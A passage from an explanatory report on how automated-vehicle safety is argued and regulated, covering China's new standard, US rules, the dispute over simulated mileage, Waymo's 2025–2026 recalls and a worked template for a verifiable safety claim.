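China's mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It covers cars, buses and lorries that drive themselves, with or without a person ready to take over. During the UN negotiations, China's representative said the national rules were based on the draft global regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions. The core requirement is therefore that manufacturers argue that their system is safe, with credible simulation as part of the evidence. The standard also specifies some behaviour directly. For example, the vehicle must manoeuvre to a low-risk state if the person who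 should take over does not.

The United States has no comparable federal regulation for automated driving. Sidley considers it almost certain that the country will not copy the UN text into its own rules, although the text may influence what US regulators regard as good evidence. Federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, which a safety case is not. A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would clarify and expand the federal regulator's authority over automated vehicles. For now, US regulators intervene mainly after something has gone wrong on the road.

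### The dispute over simulated mileage

Companies often cite the number of miles they have driven in simulation. The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis rejects this as proof of safety, according to *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* (肖, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Sifakis, who won the 2007 Turing Award and co-authored the rationality experiments by Li and colleagues, was responding to a claim that a US company had driven 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident.

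Sifakis argues that simulated miles are meaningless unless the company links them to real driving and states the weather, the roads and the vehicle's configuration. More fundamentally, he objects that engineers have no theory of coverage for automated vehicles, which would let them show that their tests include every possible dangerous situation. Without one, he sees no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe. He estimates that driving consists of about 15 kinds of manoeuvre, which developers could verify separately before the harder task of verifying their combinations.

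He is not a neutral observer, because in June 2026 he became chief scientific adviser to the AI centre of Caocao Mobility, a Chinese ride-hailing company that plans to expand its robotaxi fleet from around a hundred vehicles to 100,000 by 2030. Caocao is developing safety evidence for pick-up and drop-off points step by step, as he recommends. But his criticism also applies to Caocao's future vehicles, and others can check it without trusting him.

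In its August 2026 article, Waymo bases its safety claim on its crash record over more than 200 million driverless miles on real roads. It uses simulation to prepare for situations that its vehicles rarely meet there. Waymo says its vehicles handle "one in a million events" every week. If that means once in a million miles, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have about four such events a week, enough to check a simulator against over time. A separate program in each vehicle also checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, so Waymo's case doesn't depend entirely on testing the main driving software.

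A failure rate can be estimated from a representative sample without a coverage criterion, so Sifakis's conclusion is too strong, though he is right that a mileage total alone can't support a failure rate. Waymo's road miles are a representative sample for the cities, conditions and software versions in which it drove them. Hamlet and Taylor's calculation about 100 passed categories showed that coverage criteria did not solve the problem of establishing a failure rate for ordinary software.

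There is still dispute over how much a good road record justifies confidence in the next software version, or in the first month in a new city. Waymo needs simulation to apply its record to these new conditions, and outsiders can't check how well this works without data on how closely simulated and real results agree. One interviewee for *In the Driver's Seat* noted that developers rarely share comparable results or evaluation procedures. Another expected companies to rely less on a system's past record as scenario-based validation matures.

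### What deployed vehicles still got wrong

Three problems with Waymo's vehicles in 2025 and 2026 show what a large test programme can leave unresolved.

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights stop flashing. In October 2025 the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after a Waymo vehicle stopped for one and then drove around it, close to children who were getting off. Waymo's vehicles had driven more than 100 million miles by then.

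According to Waymo's description of the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a vehicle stopped or stopping for a bus would in some circumstances move off again before the bus had finished signalling. The vehicle would have passed a simulated test that ended once it had stopped.

Waymo updated the software in 3,067 vehicles, but the violations continued. The Robot Report describes a letter in which the school district in Austin, Texas, listed five incidents that happened after Waymo had assured it of a fix. The US National Transportation Safety Board is investigating further cases from January 2026. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that NHTSA began examining in November 2026 whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the update.

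Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so crash statistics alone would not have revealed that its vehicles were illegally passing stopped buses. Road incidents showed that the first repair was inadequate, and each one gives engineers a new scenario for regression tests. But passing those scenarios isn't enough to show that violations are rare. Waymo would need about 3,000 representative encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that a repaired vehicle illegally passes a stopped bus less than once in 1,000 encounters.

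Earlier in 2026, Waymo recalled vehicles because they could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and keep driving at speed. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some had driven past signs showing that the ramp was closed. According to a letter from NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed an update to detect and avoid such zones. In effect, Waymo reduced the ODD until it had better evidence.

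The problem led to a second recall in November. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, reports that the recalls came days after the state barred the company's vehicles from its freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, California's motor vehicle department reported that three vehicles had driven into restricted construction zones and another had tried to pass a police car that was deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries and that it was still developing a remedy.

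The other November recall concerned junctions where a person directs traffic, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall covered 4,488 vehicles, the whole driverless fleet, and that vehicles did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Three months earlier, Waymo's article had used an officer's hand signals as an example of a scene that its AI models help the vehicle understand. Press reports indicate that the company had already installed an update for this problem by the time of the recall.

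Any careful list of situations for a US robotaxi would include school buses, roadworks and police officers, so a more complete list of categories would not have been enough to prevent these failures. They depended on details within a category, such as what the vehicle did after stopping. The school bus and police cases both suggest that simulated tests should run until the signal has ended and check that the vehicle waits the whole time.

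The incidents show why a safety case needs monitoring after release. The UN rules require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles, investigate and report safety-relevant events, and use what they learn to update their list of hazards. Sidley notes that vehicles must also record data for this purpose. The incidents don't show that Waymo's vehicles are more dangerous than human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally and have a much worse overall injury record.

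### Writing a claim that others can check

"We tested 10,000 scenarios and achieved full coverage" tells an assessor almost nothing. A claim that someone else can check needs at least the parts in this table, filled in here for an imaginary motorway system:

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| ODD | German motorways, dry or wet, no snow, up to 130 km/h |
| Software version | Release 4.2, unchanged throughout the campaign |
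| Source of scenarios | 30,000 independent samples of motorway traffic, weighted to match its seasons and times of day |
| Coverage criterion | All pairs of bins for ten named parameters; 98% filled, with a list of the empty ones |
| Runs | 6,000 drawn from the operational distribution, 3,000 from searches and 1,000 regression tests |
| Failures | None in the random runs; 12 in the searches, which engineers traced to two faults that both cause unnecessary stops |
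| Simulator validation | Near-miss rates agree with road tests to within 2 percentage points; no validation for crashes or low sun |
| Estimated unseen share | 24 categories appeared exactly once in the 30,000 samples, so about 0.08% |
| Monitoring after release | The company reviews all hard braking and traffic violations, and suspends driving in the affected conditions if a set limit is exceeded |

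The random runs show with 95% confidence that this version fails in fewer than 1 in 2,000 simulated scenarios of the recorded kinds. If the vehicle also failed in every unseen scenario, the limit would be about 1 in 770. That figure still assumes that the simulator is accurate and that the estimated share of unseen scenarios is correct.

For the search results, the developer should describe the two faults, how often the conditions that trigger them occur, and why it considers the faults acceptable. It can't calculate a failure rate from the 12 failures, because the 3,000 scenarios were chosen rather than sampled at random. If it repairs the faults before release, it has to repeat the 6,000 random runs.

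The claim also has to match the decision it supports. If an hour of driving contains 120 scenarios, one failure in 2,000 scenarios means a failure about every 17 hours. Depending on what counts as a failure, that may be acceptable for a road trial with a trained driver ready to take over, but it is far too often for driverless operation. The trial would provide road data for the next version of the claim, including data on low sun, a condition for which the simulator had not been validated.
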